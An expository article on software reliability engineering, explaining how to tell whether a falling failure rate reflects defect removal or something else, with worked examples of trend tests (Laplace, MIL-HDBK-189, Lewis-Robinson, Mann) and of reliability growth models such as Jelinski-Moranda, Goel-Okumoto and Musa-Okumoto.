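# Distinguishing Removable Defects from Random Failure in Software and AI Reliability

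## Defects, random failure and what a falling failure rate can mean

Reliability engineering is the study of how often and why systems fail, and how well those failures can be predicted. Its software branch developed in the early 1970s. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Engineers estimate that probability from a failure record, which at its simplest is a list of the times when the system failed.

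In many such records, failures become less frequent over time. The usual explanation is that people have been finding and fixing the system's defects. This idea is older than software engineering. In 1956, Northrop Aircraft built a model for complex systems whose reliability improved as engineers changed them. The explanation is often right, but recorded failures can also become rarer without any repairs, either by luck or because people use the system less, use it differently or stop reporting failures.

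### Defects, failures and use

A failure is an observed event in which the system departs from its requirements. A defect, also called a fault or a bug, is a cause of failure in the system itself, such as a wrong instruction or a case the designer forgot. Lyu uses "defect" for either cause or effect where the difference is unimportant. Most of the difficulty in reading a failure record is telling the two apart, so it is better to use the word only for the cause. One defect can produce a thousand failures, or none if nobody runs the faulty code.

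Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, divide a program's working life into runs. Each run turns inputs into outputs and takes processor time. A run fails if its outputs do not meet the requirements or arrive too late. To stop the same failure from happening again, someone has to change the program's instructions.

A count of failures means little without the exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred, because a program can fail only when someone runs it. Until 1975 software modellers measured exposure in calendar time, which did not properly account for how heavily people used the program. John Musa then proposed execution time, the processor time a program uses, and Lyu reports that the change simplified the models and improved their predictions. Modellers who cannot measure execution time may count transactions or test cases instead, or miles for a vehicle.

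The kind of use matters as well as the amount. Strictly, a failure rate describes a program under a particular operational profile, which lists the kinds of input or situation the program meets and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

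### Why deterministic software fails at unpredictable times

An ordinary program does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same internal state and with the same timing. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that in this sense software reliability is meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or does not. But users see failures at irregular times, and this irregularity comes from the inputs.

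An invoicing program might have a defect at a fixed place in its code that makes it miscalculate the tax on every order of more than 99 items. If one order in 10,000 is that large and the firm takes 500 orders a day, the program fails about once every 20 days, but nobody can predict which day. Lyu calls the inputs that trigger a given defect its fail set. How often the defect causes failures depends on how many inputs the fail set contains and how often users supply them. Some inputs run the faulty code without causing a failure because the other conditions for failure are absent.

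A second source of uncertainty is ignorance of the defects themselves. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, observe that if engineers knew which untried inputs would cause failures, they could fix the program. Since they know neither the defects nor the future inputs, they need probability for software just as they do for hardware.

Butler and Finelli show how this produces a constant failure rate. Suppose each input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure, and *K* inputs arrive per unit of time. The chance of running for a time *t* without failure is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very nearly e^(−*Kpt*) because *p* is small. That is the survival curve of a system with a constant failure rate λ = *Kp*. For the invoicing program, λ is 0.05 a day, so the chance of at least one failure in 20 days is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

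The standard model of random failure, the constant-rate Poisson process, makes the same assumption for a system that keeps operating after it fails. Failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. Over an exposure *T*, the expected number of failures is λ*T*, and the probability of exactly *k* failures is (λ*T*)^*k* e^(−λ*T*) / *k*!. The gaps between failures average 1/λ but vary widely, and a long period without failure does not change the chance of another. Independence is an idealisation, since one wholesale customer might place six large orders in a morning. However, Lyu cites Musa's study of failure data from 15 projects, which found no significant correlation between failures.

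If a program has several defects, its failure rate is the sum of their separate rates. An unchanged program in steady use should therefore keep failing at a constant rate. Musa and Ackerman give the example of software permanently installed in a computer terminal. If engineers remove a defect, the program's failure rate falls by the amount that defect contributed.

A falling rate requires a Poisson process in which λ varies with time. The expected number of failures up to time *t*, written *M*(*t*), is the area under the rate curve. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two common forms. In the power law, *M*(*t*) = *at*^*b*, and the rate falls when *b* is less than 1. In the exponential law, the rate is e^(α + β*t*), which falls when β is negative. Both formulas describe only the shape of the decline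 and have no term for defects, so they would fit just as well if failures had become rarer for a reason other than defect removal.

### Two quantities called "failure rate"

Engineers use "failure rate" for two quantities. The hazard is the chance of a first failure in the next instant, given none so far. It suits light bulbs, which fail once and leave the population. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure in a system that can be repaired after a failure and keep running. The hazard is *f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)), where *F*(*t*) is the proportion of units that have failed by time *t* and *f*(*t*) is its slope. The failure intensity is the slope of *M*(*t*), the expected number of failures by time *t*.

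Sources define failure-rate terms inconsistently. A glossary from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) defines "failure rate" differently for repairable and non-repairable systems. Lyu uses "rate of occurrence of failures" to mean the hazard, while NIST reserves the phrase for the failure intensity and calls it incorrect to speak of a hazard rate for a repairable system. Ascher (1970) was already trying to separate the terms in *Hazard Functions, Renewal Rates and Peril Rates*.

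A small invented example shows the harm. Two systems each fail five times in 310 hours, and engineers restart them after each failure.

| System | Gaps between failures, in order (hours) | Failures in first 155 hours | Failures in last 155 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 | 0 | 5 |

System A is getting better and System B is getting worse. Suppose an analyst treats the five gaps as the lifetimes of five separate units. Three units fail within the first 40 hours, during which the five together run for 150 hours, so the hazard is 3/150, or 0.02 per hour. The other two run for a further 160 hours between them before failing, so the hazard is then 2/160, or 0.0125 per hour. The calculation ignores the order of the gaps, so it shows the hazard falling by more than a third for both systems. The analyst would report a falling failure rate for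 System B even though it is breaking down more and more often. Five gaps are too few to establish a trend, but more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. HBK's *Avoiding a Common Mistake in the Analysis of Repairable Systems*, an article from a maker of engineering software, uses field data from a race car to warn against the same procedure.

The confusion between hazard and failure intensity persists partly because it causes no error in the simplest case, a constant-rate Poisson process, where both equal λ. The two differ when the rate changes, which is when someone wants to know whether repairs are working.

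### Random and systematic failure in safety standards

Safety engineers also distinguish failures that happen at random from failures that follow from a mistake. The best-known source of this distinction is IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. Lundteigen and Rausand define both types in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like can eliminate it. Software failures are systematic, as is the failure of a valve that a fitter installed backwards.

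Engineers assign random hardware failures a rate, often a constant one, and include it in a calculation for the whole system. They address systematic failures with methods to prevent, detect and correct mistakes. Manufacturers' published failure rates therefore cover mainly random hardware failures. Lundteigen and Rausand note that users' records also include systematic failures, some of which happened once before someone corrected the cause, while others keep recurring. The failure rates that users experience are often higher than the manufacturers' figures.

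Probability can apply to systematic failures as well as random ones. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, which reproduces a technical report on safety systems from the International Organization for Standardization, comes close to ruling this out. It treats systematic failures as the contrary of random ones because they occur with probability 1 once certain conditions hold. But those conditions may themselves arise at random, and Lundteigen and Rausand accept that one can then argue that systematic failures do too. Littlewood and Strigini find the label "somewhat misleading" for this reason, since it describes how a fault turns into a failure and leaves open the pattern of failures that a user sees. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at its highest safety level.

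Practitioners have also criticized the definitions. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Morgan (2018) called them "more than a little mystifying". Morgan also thought the first definition was incomplete, and raised the case of stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory.

Much of the trouble goes away once we separate two meanings of "random": that nobody can predict when a failure will occur, and that it has no cause that changing the system would remove. The invoicing failure is random only in the first sense, because its timing is unpredictable but it is entirely removable. The year 2000 date problem was random in neither sense, since it was removable and everyone knew the day it would occur. Hardware failures are not necessarily random in the second sense either. The division error in Intel's Pentium chip, which led to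 a mass recall in 1994, was a design fault, and Lyu notes that engineers can model such faults just as they model software faults.

So even a record that fits the constant-rate Poisson process perfectly is no evidence that the system has no removable defects. The invoicing program would produce such a record until someone fixed it. Many AI systems complicate the second question because their outputs are partly random, so they may fail on an input in one run and succeed on the same input in the next.

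### What can make a failure rate fall

Lyu gives a typical record from software under test, with 16 failures in the first 32 hours, 3 in the next 8 and 5 in the last 32. Such a decline could have several causes, and more than one can act at once.

Sometimes there is direct evidence that a failure rate fell because engineers removed defects. Butler and Finelli reprint results from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded a program's failure probability at successive stages of debugging. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first removal, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. The third removal cut the failure probability about fortyfold, but the fourth cut it by only a fifth. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that progress tends to slow because engineers first find and fix the defects that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely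 cause failures and are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. Reliability growth models build on this account and treat a fall in failure intensity as the result of defect removal. However, a repair can also have no effect or introduce a new defect, so a list of completed fixes does not by itself explain a decline.

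**Chance.** Suppose a system fails 8 times in one month and 4 times in the next, with equal use. If its failure rate never changed, each of the 12 failures was equally likely to fall in either month, and a drop at least this large would occur 19% of the time. The halving is therefore weak evidence that the rate fell. For Lyu's split of 16 against 5, the same calculation gives about 1.3%, provided that use was equal in the two periods. Trend tests make this reasoning more rigorous, but ruling out chance does not show which other cause produced the drop.

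**Changed exposure.** If the 72 hours in Lyu's record were wall-clock hours, the testers may have run the program less towards the end. A change in the operational profile can also lower the failure rate. If the invoicing firm lost its wholesale customers, the tax failures would stop even though the defect remained. Musa and Ackerman describe a project whose testers avoided repeating similar cases in order to find failures faster. The expected failure intensity in ordinary use was half that measured in test. If the two records were joined, the rate would halve on the day of release without any repair.

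A recorded failure rate can fall because reporting has changed. Most failures are recorded only if somebody notices and reports them. Musa and Ackerman advise suppliers to encourage customers to report minor failures as well as major ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that users of office software often cannot tell a software failure from their own misunderstanding, and blame themselves. Users who have learned to live with a fault may well stop reporting it. The people who keep the record can also change what it includes. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, databases often leave out installation faults because engineers typically correct them in the first months of operation.

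A pooled record may cover both weak and sound units. The weak ones tend to fail early and drop out, so the hazard among the survivors falls. NIST describes an early period of falling hazard in the life of most products, usually lasting from several weeks to a few months. The decline can be large and is easy to mistake for improvement, even when each surviving unit is exactly as likely to fail tomorrow as it was on its first day.

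## Preparing a failure record and testing it for a trend

An analyst has to establish that failures became rarer before asking why. This takes a record in which "failure" and "hour of use" keep the same meaning throughout, and a test of whether the decline is larger than chance would often produce. The record deserves at least as much care as the test, because a calculation on badly kept data can look sound.

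### What to write down

The first step is to define what counts as a failure. Musa and Ackerman want this settled before system testing starts, and they sort failures into classes by severity. If a team decides halfway through testing that misaligned text no longer counts, the recorded failure rate drops that day. The team can repair the record by applying the new definition to the old reports, or by analysing only a class of failures whose definition never changed, such as crashes.

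Measuring the time between failures by calendar instead of processor time can reverse the trend. Musa and Ackerman print part of the record of a project that had 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, spread over 73 days. The third failure came a week after the second, but only 113 seconds of processor time after it. The 98th came on the same day as the 97th, after 1,800 seconds of processor time. The gap therefore shrank from a week to less than a day on the calendar, but grew sixteenfold in processor time. For software that customers already use, Musa and Ackerman suggest building in a usage meter, which customers could read out at intervals and whenever they report a failure.

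Each entry should also include the version that was running, and the log should give the exposure at which each version came into use. If fixes are responsible for a decline in the failure rate, the rate should fall in steps when they are installed. A decline that starts two weeks before the release needs another explanation. Version records also show the boundaries between stretches of data. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a reference page from a software vendor, restricts a widely used growth model to a single phase of testing.

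The log also needs to record when observation started and ended, and why it ended. Stopping after a fixed 1,000 hours produces statistically different data from stopping at the tenth failure, so the formulas differ slightly.

### First sightings and repeats

The least obvious choice is whether to count repeats of a failure already seen. If nobody fixes any of a program's defects, and defect *i* causes failures at the rate λᵢ, the total failure rate stays constant at Σλᵢ.

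Now suppose the log keeps only the first failure from each defect, as happens when support staff close later reports as duplicates. The chance that defect *i* has not yet appeared at time *t* is e^(−λᵢ*t*), so it contributes first failures at the expected rate λᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*). The expected rate for the whole program is Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*), which falls from the start even though the program has not improved.

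With three defects whose rates are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 per hour, the two ways of counting give these results:

| Hours of use | All failures, per hour | First sightings, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.061 | 0.002 |

Users would see an average of 6.1 failures in both the first and second 100 hours. A log that records only the first occurrence of each defect would gain an average of 1.7 entries in the first 100 hours and 0.3 in the second.

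Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, derived the same formula for the opposite case, in which engineers remove each defect the first time it causes a failure. A log that records only the first sighting of each defect therefore has the same statistical pattern whether every fix worked at once or nobody fixed anything, so nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the fixes worked. Public lists of security vulnerabilities are logs of this kind because they normally list each vulnerability only once.

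Musa and Ackerman nevertheless advise against counting repeats of a failure while its fix is pending. This suits their purpose of forecasting how a program will behave as a team works through its defects, because a slow repair queue would distort the forecast. But the convention assumes the repair will succeed, so it is unsuitable for testing whether it did.

Repeat failures from the same defect help show whether a fix worked. Suppose that at hour 20 engineers fix a defect with a failure rate of 0.05 per hour, and it causes no failures in the next 80 hours. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of seeing no failures would be e^(−4), or about 2%. For a defect with a rate of 0.001 per hour, the chance would be 92%, so 80 hours without a failure is almost no evidence that the fix worked. The best log records every failure, labels it with its defect if known, and marks the first failure from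 each defect. An analyst can then recover either the full series of failures or the series of first failures.

The formula depends on the defects acting independently and on steady, random inputs. Miller reports that G. E. Migneault, in experiments at a NASA laboratory, saw a program with two defects fail more often than their separate failure rates would predict. The formula also does not hold when inputs change systematically over time.

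### Testing against a constant rate

In an invented record that counts all failures, including repeats, operators watched a system for 1,000 hours and it failed at 10, 25, 50, 90, 150, 230, 330, 460, 620 and 830 hours. Eight of the ten failures came in the first half. If the failure rate had been constant, eight or more of the ten would fall in the first half 5.5% of the time. This calculation uses only the half in which each failure fell, so it leaves out information in the exact times.

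*A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis* (Tsang, 2012) starts with a plot of cumulative failures against time. The line is roughly straight if the failure rate is constant and flattens if the system is improving. The plot helps reveal odd features, such as a month with no data, but it doesn't measure how often chance alone would bend the line as much.

In both standard tests, the analyst tries to reject the null hypothesis that failures follow a constant-rate Poisson process. Both tests rely on the fact that, under this hypothesis, given that *n* failures occurred in a period of length *T*, their times behave like *n* points chosen independently and uniformly at random over the period.

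**The Laplace test.** A point scattered at random over the period has mean *T*/2 and variance *T*²/12. The sum of *n* failure times should therefore be near *nT*/2, with variance *nT*²/12. The test statistic is the distance between the actual and expected sums, measured in standard deviations:

*U* = (Σ*t*ᵢ − *nT*/2) / (*T*√(*n*/12))

If the null hypothesis is true, *U* follows a standard normal distribution very closely. According to Kvaløy and Lindqvist (1998), in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data*, three failures are enough for this approximation. A negative *U* means the failures came early, as they would in an improving system.

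The ten failure times add up to 2,795, against an expected 5,000. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(10/12), or 913, so *U* = −2,205/913 = −2.42. If the failure rate were constant, *U* would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, 1.6% of the time. This is the p-value, and analysts conventionally reject the null hypothesis when it is below 5%.

**The MIL-HDBK-189 test.** The name comes from a US military handbook of 1981, which the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) superseded. The statistic is

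χ² = 2Σln(*T*/*t*ᵢ)

Under the same null hypothesis, χ² exactly follows a chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, however few the failures. The test suits the power law *M*(*t*) = *at*^*b*, for which the null hypothesis is *b* = 1. The standard estimate of *b* is *n*/Σln(*T*/*t*ᵢ), so a large χ² corresponds to a small estimate of *b* and an improving system. Tsang's review links small values with improvement, which is correct for the estimate of *b* but not for χ².

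For the ten failures, Σln(*T*/*t*ᵢ) is 19.6, so χ² is 39.2 on 20 degrees of freedom. If the failure rate were constant, 95% of χ² values would lie between 9.6 and 34.2. The two-sided p-value is 1.2%, and the estimate of *b* is 0.51.

If the operators had stopped at the tenth failure, the analyst would set *T* to 830 hours and leave that failure out of both sums, because its time would only mark the end of the period. *U* would be −2.46 and χ² would be 35.5 on 18 degrees of freedom, and the conclusion would be much the same.

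The MIL-HDBK-189 test is more sensitive to early failures than the Laplace test. The first failure, at 10 hours, contributes 9.2 of the 39.2 in the MIL-HDBK-189 statistic, and the last contributes 0.4. Had the first failure come at 1 hour, χ² would have risen to 43.8, while *U* would have moved by only 0.01. Anyone using the MIL-HDBK-189 test should therefore check that the earliest times are accurate and that the clock started at the right moment. In theory, it is the best test when the rate follows a power law, and the Laplace test is best when the rate follows an exponential law. Choosing between them after seeing both results raises the risk of finding a trend by chance, so the analyst should choose beforehand.

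Both tests are designed to detect a rate that moves in one direction. If the rate fell and then rose back symmetrically, the average failure time would stay at the midpoint of the period, so *U* would be near zero. Kvaløy and Lindqvist propose a test based on the Anderson-Darling statistic, which measures how far the failure times depart from an even scatter anywhere in the period. They simulated 12 patterns in which the rate fell, levelled off and rose again, and this test was the most powerful for every one.

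### When the gaps are irregular

A small p-value in either test means that the data fit a constant-rate Poisson process badly. The cause may be a trend, but it may also be that failures come in bursts separated by long quiet spells, with no overall change. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modelling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, correctly states that rejecting the Poisson hypothesis shows only that the process is not a constant-rate Poisson process. Lindqvist cites simulations in which the Laplace and MIL-HDBK-189 tests were seriously misleading for systems with irregular gaps between failures and no trend. Minitab's *What is a trend test?*, a help page for statistical software, wrongly advises users who reject the hypothesis to conclude that there is a trend.

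The Lewis-Robinson and Mann tests use a wider null hypothesis, that failures follow a renewal process. The gaps between failures are still independent and drawn from one unchanging distribution, but that distribution can have any shape, so very short and very long gaps may both be common.

The Lewis-Robinson statistic is the Laplace statistic divided by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between failures. This coefficient is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. It is 1 for a constant-rate Poisson process, so the division changes little. If the gaps are more variable than that, the coefficient exceeds 1 and the division moves the statistic towards zero.

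The Mann test compares every pair of gaps and counts the pairs in which the later gap is longer. With *n* gaps there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the gaps come in no particular order, the later gap should be longer in about half of the pairs, and the count has variance *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5)/72. The test ignores how much longer one gap is than another, so a single very long gap cannot dominate the result.

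A second invented system, also watched for 1,000 hours, failed at 100, 104, 106, 113, 116, 366, 371, 372, 380 and 780 hours. The table compares its record with the first, with two-sided p-values in brackets.

| Test | Gaps that lengthen steadily | Failures in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | −2.42 (1.6%) | −2.40 (1.6%) |
| MIL-HDBK-189 | 39.2 (1.2%) | 30.7 (12%) |
| Lewis-Robinson | −3.00 (0.3%) | −1.36 (18%) |
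| Mann | 45 of 45 pairs (under 0.001%) | 26 of 45 pairs (60%) |

The Laplace test does not distinguish between the two records because it counts each failure as separate evidence, even though the second system's ten failures came in only about three episodes. If the null hypothesis allows irregular gaps, the evidence for a trend in that system disappears. The evidence for a trend in the first system gets stronger, because its gaps grow every time. Real records are seldom so tidy. ReliaWiki lists 22 failure times from a prototype that engineers modified during a 620-hour test, with gaps ranging from 2 to 119 hours. The coefficient of variation is 0.99, and all four tests indicate an improvement, with p-values below 1%.

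Ignoring the regularity of the gaps between events can also exaggerate a trend. Lindqvist reanalysed medical data on the intervals between waves of contraction in the gut, which vary less in length than those of a Poisson process. A power-law model that assumed a Poisson process gave an exponent of 1.45, which means a sharply rising rate, and a p-value of about 0.1%. A model that allowed for the regularity gave an exponent of 1.14 and a p-value of 4.1%.

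For software in steady use, the Poisson hypothesis is a reasonable starting point, but it becomes doubtful when one failure makes another more likely, for example because users keep retrying a failed request. Short gaps between failures then tend to follow short gaps, and even the renewal hypothesis is too narrow. Lindqvist describes how Elvebakk dealt with both problems by resampling. The analyst draws many artificial records from the observed gaps, computes the Laplace statistic for each, and checks how unusual the real record's statistic is. Drawing neighbouring gaps together in blocks preserves the bursts. In simulations, the version for independent gaps usually did better than the Lewis-Robinson test and lost little power when the failures followed a Poisson process.

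### Few failures

With few failures, a test will often miss a real decline in the failure rate. We can calculate how often the MIL-HDBK-189 test does so when the rate follows a power law, because *b* times the statistic then has the same chi-square distribution as before. The table gives the chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. On average, the second half of the period has 59% fewer failures than the first when *b* = 0.5, and about a third fewer when *b* = 0.75.

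| Failures in the record | Chance of detection, *b* = 0.5 | Chance of detection, *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 15 | 79% | 23% |
| 35 | 98% | 44% |

These figures show the test at its best, since it is the best test for a power law and real declines need not follow one. A team that cut its failures by a third and then recorded ten would get a significant result less than one time in five. When a test fails to reject the constant-rate model, Minitab calls that model the better choice because it is simpler. That may be sensible advice for choosing a model, but simplicity is a poor reason to tell the team that its repairs achieved nothing. An estimate of *b* with a range of uncertainty is more useful here than a pass-or-fail result, because it shows which sizes of improvement are consistent with the data.

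The more reliable a program is, the longer it takes to collect enough failures to test for a trend. Teams can count minor failures as well, or combine the records of several installations.

### Duplicate reports and clustered counts

Suppose three customers report each of the ten failures in the first record, and the support desk logs 30 failures. The distance between the actual and expected sums triples, but the standard deviation grows only by √3. The Laplace statistic therefore goes from −2.42 to −4.18, and the p-value from 1.6% to about 0.003%, even though the extra reports add no new information about the system.

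Statisticians call such data overdispersed, because the weekly failure counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean. If the variance is φ times the mean, the Laplace statistic is too large by a factor of about √φ, and dividing by √φ corrects it. The analyst has to estimate φ from the scatter around the trend, because a real decline also spreads out the weekly counts. It is better to merge reports of the same incident before the analysis, but the rule for merging must stay the same throughout. Later failures caused by the same defect are separate incidents, and deleting them would turn the record back into a log of first sightings.

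*A Power Comparison of Robust Tests for Monotonic Trends in Recurrent Events* (Yue, 2018) studies another solution, a family of tests that work directly on the failure rate over time, without strong assumptions about how failures cluster. Like the other methods, these tests need enough independent episodes to show how much the counts vary when nothing has changed.

### Several systems in one record

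Combining the failure records of several systems makes a trend easier to detect because there are more failures to test. Lindqvist plotted the air-conditioner failures of a single aircraft and found no departure from a straight line. But after fitting one model to the whole fleet, allowing each aircraft its own failure rate, Lindqvist found a slight worsening, with a p-value of 2.2%.

Pooling systems that fail at different rates and were observed for different periods can create a false trend. Suppose a weak system fails 0.02 times an hour and its owner withdraws it after 500 hours, while a sound one fails 0.002 times an hour and runs for 1,000. The two systems have about 11 failures in their first 500 hours, or 1,000 system-hours combined, and the sound system has about one in the next 500. The pooled rate drops from 0.011 to 0.002 failures per system-hour, although neither system's own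 rate changed.

Kvaløy and Lindqvist compare two ways of extending the Laplace and MIL-HDBK-189 tests to several systems. The combined version measures each failure against the observation period of its own system. Its null hypothesis is that each system has a constant failure rate, which may differ between systems. The TTT-based version (for "total time on test") merges all the failures into one sequence and adjusts for how many systems were under observation at each moment. Its null hypothesis is that all the systems have the same constant rate, so a significant result may mean only that the systems differ.

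In their simulations of five identical systems, the TTT-based tests were far more powerful. When the systems had different constant rates, the TTT-based tests raised false alarms more than 10% of the time in one set of simulations and less than the intended 5% in another. The combined test is therefore safer for machines that differ in design or workload, and Tsang likewise advises pooling test statistics instead of failure times. ReliaSoft's *Hypothesis Tests* describes a test of whether several systems share the same power-law exponent. Systems can pass it and still have different rates, so passing does not make the TTT-based tests safe.

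### Repeated looks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test whose timing is fixed in advance. Teams with a dashboard may instead test every week and announce an improvement the first time the p-value falls below 5%. Suppose the true failure rate is constant and the record is long enough for the normal approximation. An analyst who applies the Laplace test at 500 hours and again at 1,000 has about a 9% chance of at least one false alarm. With tests at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 hours, the chance is about 18%. It rises quickly because the correlation between one result and the next is only 0.35. Doubling the period moves the midpoint, so failures that counted as late now count as early.

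The simplest protection against false alarms is to fix the date of the test beforehand. Another is to require stronger evidence at each test. For example, requiring a p-value below 1.25% at each of four planned tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

Some procedures are designed for repeated checking. Musa and Ackerman recommend one for customers who want to know whether delivered software meets its target failure rate. After each failure, the customer plots the number of failures against the hours of use on a chart with three regions: accept, reject and continue testing. The boundaries account for the repeated checks and limit the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the software to 10% each. In their example, the target is 0.1 failures per processor hour. The first two failures, at 8 and 16 hours, fall in the continue region, and the third, at 62 hours,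 falls in the accept region. Because the chart tests only whether the failure rate is low enough, a program can pass without having improved.

### From a changed rate to its cause

When the record is sound and the null hypothesis suits the system, a significant result is good evidence that the rate of recorded failures changed during the period. It is not evidence that the trend will continue. Kvaløy and Lindqvist, following the reliability engineers Ascher and Feingold, warn that an apparent trend may be part of a slow oscillation.

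The p-value also can't be used to tell why the rate changed. *Trend Analysis*, a chapter on managing software reliability, names the removal of faults as one reason for a changing trend and less effective testing as another. Both can make failures rarer, but a manager would want to respond to them in opposite ways.

In the ten-failure record, five of the failures came in the first 200 hours. Suppose the hours were clock time and half of all the transactions also took place in those 200 hours. The system would then have failed just as often per transaction in the last 800 hours as in the first 200. The Laplace statistic would still be −2.42, and failures per hour would still have declined, but only because customers ran fewer transactions per hour.

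## Fitting a model that reads the decline as defect removal

A trend test only compares a failure record with a constant failure rate. A reliability growth model assumes that the rate fell because people removed defects. It uses the shape of the decline to estimate the program's current failure rate, the number of failures still to come and sometimes the number of defects left. Managers want these estimates when choosing a release date, but the estimates depend on the assumption about defect removal, which fitting the model does not test.

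### Six models of debugging

In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda published the first reliability growth model made specifically for software. The model assumes that a program starts with *N* defects, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers remove a defect as soon as it causes a failure. After *i* fixes, the failure intensity is φ(*N* − *i*). It stays constant between failures and drops by φ at each fix until it reaches zero.

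In 1979, Goel and Okumoto kept the assumption that every defect has the same failure rate but replaced the stepwise decline with a smooth one. Their intensity is *N*φe^(−φ*t*), where *N* is the expected number of defects and need not be a whole number. This is the falling exponential law from the NIST handbook with renamed parameters, and only the new names refer to defects.

Defects are unlikely to have equal rates. The program in the earlier example has three defects, with rates of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 per hour. The first failure has an 82% chance of coming from the defect with the highest rate, and fixing that defect removes 82% of the failure intensity. If the rates were equal, the first fix would remove a third. Littlewood's 1981 model lets the rates differ by drawing each one from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions for positive quantities, with mean α/β. A defect that has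 caused no failure by time *t* probably has a low rate, and its expected rate is α/(β + *t*). The intensity after *i* fixes is therefore (*N* − *i*)α/(β + *t*). Defects with high rates tend to be found and fixed first, so later fixes reduce the intensity by less. The intensity also falls between failures, because each hour without a failure is evidence that the remaining defects have low rates.

All three models assume that a fix always helps, an assumption Littlewood and Verrall had already dropped in 1973. In their model the program gets a new failure rate after every fix, drawn at random from a gamma distribution with mean α/ψ(*i*), where *i* numbers the gaps between failures. If ψ(*i*) rises steadily, for example as β₁ + β₂*i*, the gaps tend to lengthen, but any single draw may be higher than the last. With α = 2 and ψ growing by 10% from one gap to the next, a fix has a 46% chance of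 making the program less reliable. An analyst can't observe the rate directly, and so should expect an intensity of α/(ψ(*i*) + *s*) *s* hours after the latest failure.

The Musa-Okumoto model of 1984 has the intensity γ/(β + *t*). The expected number of failures by time *t* is γ ln(1 + *t*/β), which grows without limit, so the program never runs out of defects. Each expected failure multiplies the intensity by the same factor, e^(−1/γ), whereas each fix in the Jelinski-Moranda model subtracts a fixed amount from it.

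The power law is the oldest of the six. Duane used it in 1964 as a learning curve for reliability, and Crow turned it into a Poisson process ten years later. Its intensity is *abt*^(*b*−1), where neither *a* nor *b* is a number of defects. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the exposure *t* cuts the intensity by 29%. The formula makes the intensity infinite at time zero, which is impossible in a real system. *Software Reliability Models for Fault-Tolerant Avionics Computers and Related Topics* (Miller, 1987) describes a modified version by Littlewood that starts at a finite value.

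### One family behind most of them

In a 1985 report, Miller showed that five of these six models share one account of debugging, in which each defect causes its first failure after an exponentially distributed time and someone then removes it. The expected intensity is Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*), the same sum that describes a log of first sightings, and the models differ only in their lists of rates λᵢ. If all *N* rates equal φ, for instance, the sum is *N*φe^(−φ*t*), which is the intensity of the Goel-Okumoto model and the expected intensity of the Jelinski-Moranda model.

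For unequal rates, suppose that the number of defects with rates near λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ). Adding up their contributions gives

∫ λe^(−λ*t*) · *c*λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ) dλ = *c*Γ(α + 1) / (β + *t*)^(α+1)

where the integral runs over all positive rates and *c*Γ(α + 1) is a constant. The shape parameter α then selects the model:

| Shape α | Model | Defects at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching −1 | Constant rate | So many tiny ones that fixing them makes no difference |
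| Between −1 and 0, with β = 0 | Power law, *b* = −α | Infinitely many |
| 0 | Musa-Okumoto | Infinitely many |
| Above 0 | Littlewood | A limited number with unequal rates |
| Approaching infinity, with α/β fixed | Goel-Okumoto and Jelinski-Moranda | A limited number with equal rates |

The other parameter, β, is added to *t* in the formula, so it acts like debugging done before the record began. Because the models have no sharp boundaries between them, Miller proposed treating them as one and suggested calling it the J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C model.

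Experiments have to settle which shape suits real software. In Nagel's repeated debugging runs, when defects were ranked from the highest rate to the lowest, each rate was roughly a fixed fraction of the one before it. For the late, rare defects, that pattern leads to the Musa-Okumoto curve. R. W. Phillips found a different pattern in IBM software, where the number of defects with a given rate followed an inverse power of the rate, which leads to the power law. Neither finding supports the assumption that all defects have equal rates. The experiments also showed large differences between programmers, even when they worked to the same specification.

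The Littlewood-Verrall model is outside the family because it treats the gaps between failures as independent. If a program has three or more defects with unequal rates, removing them one by one makes the gaps depend on each other, since the length of each gap gives evidence about which defects are gone.

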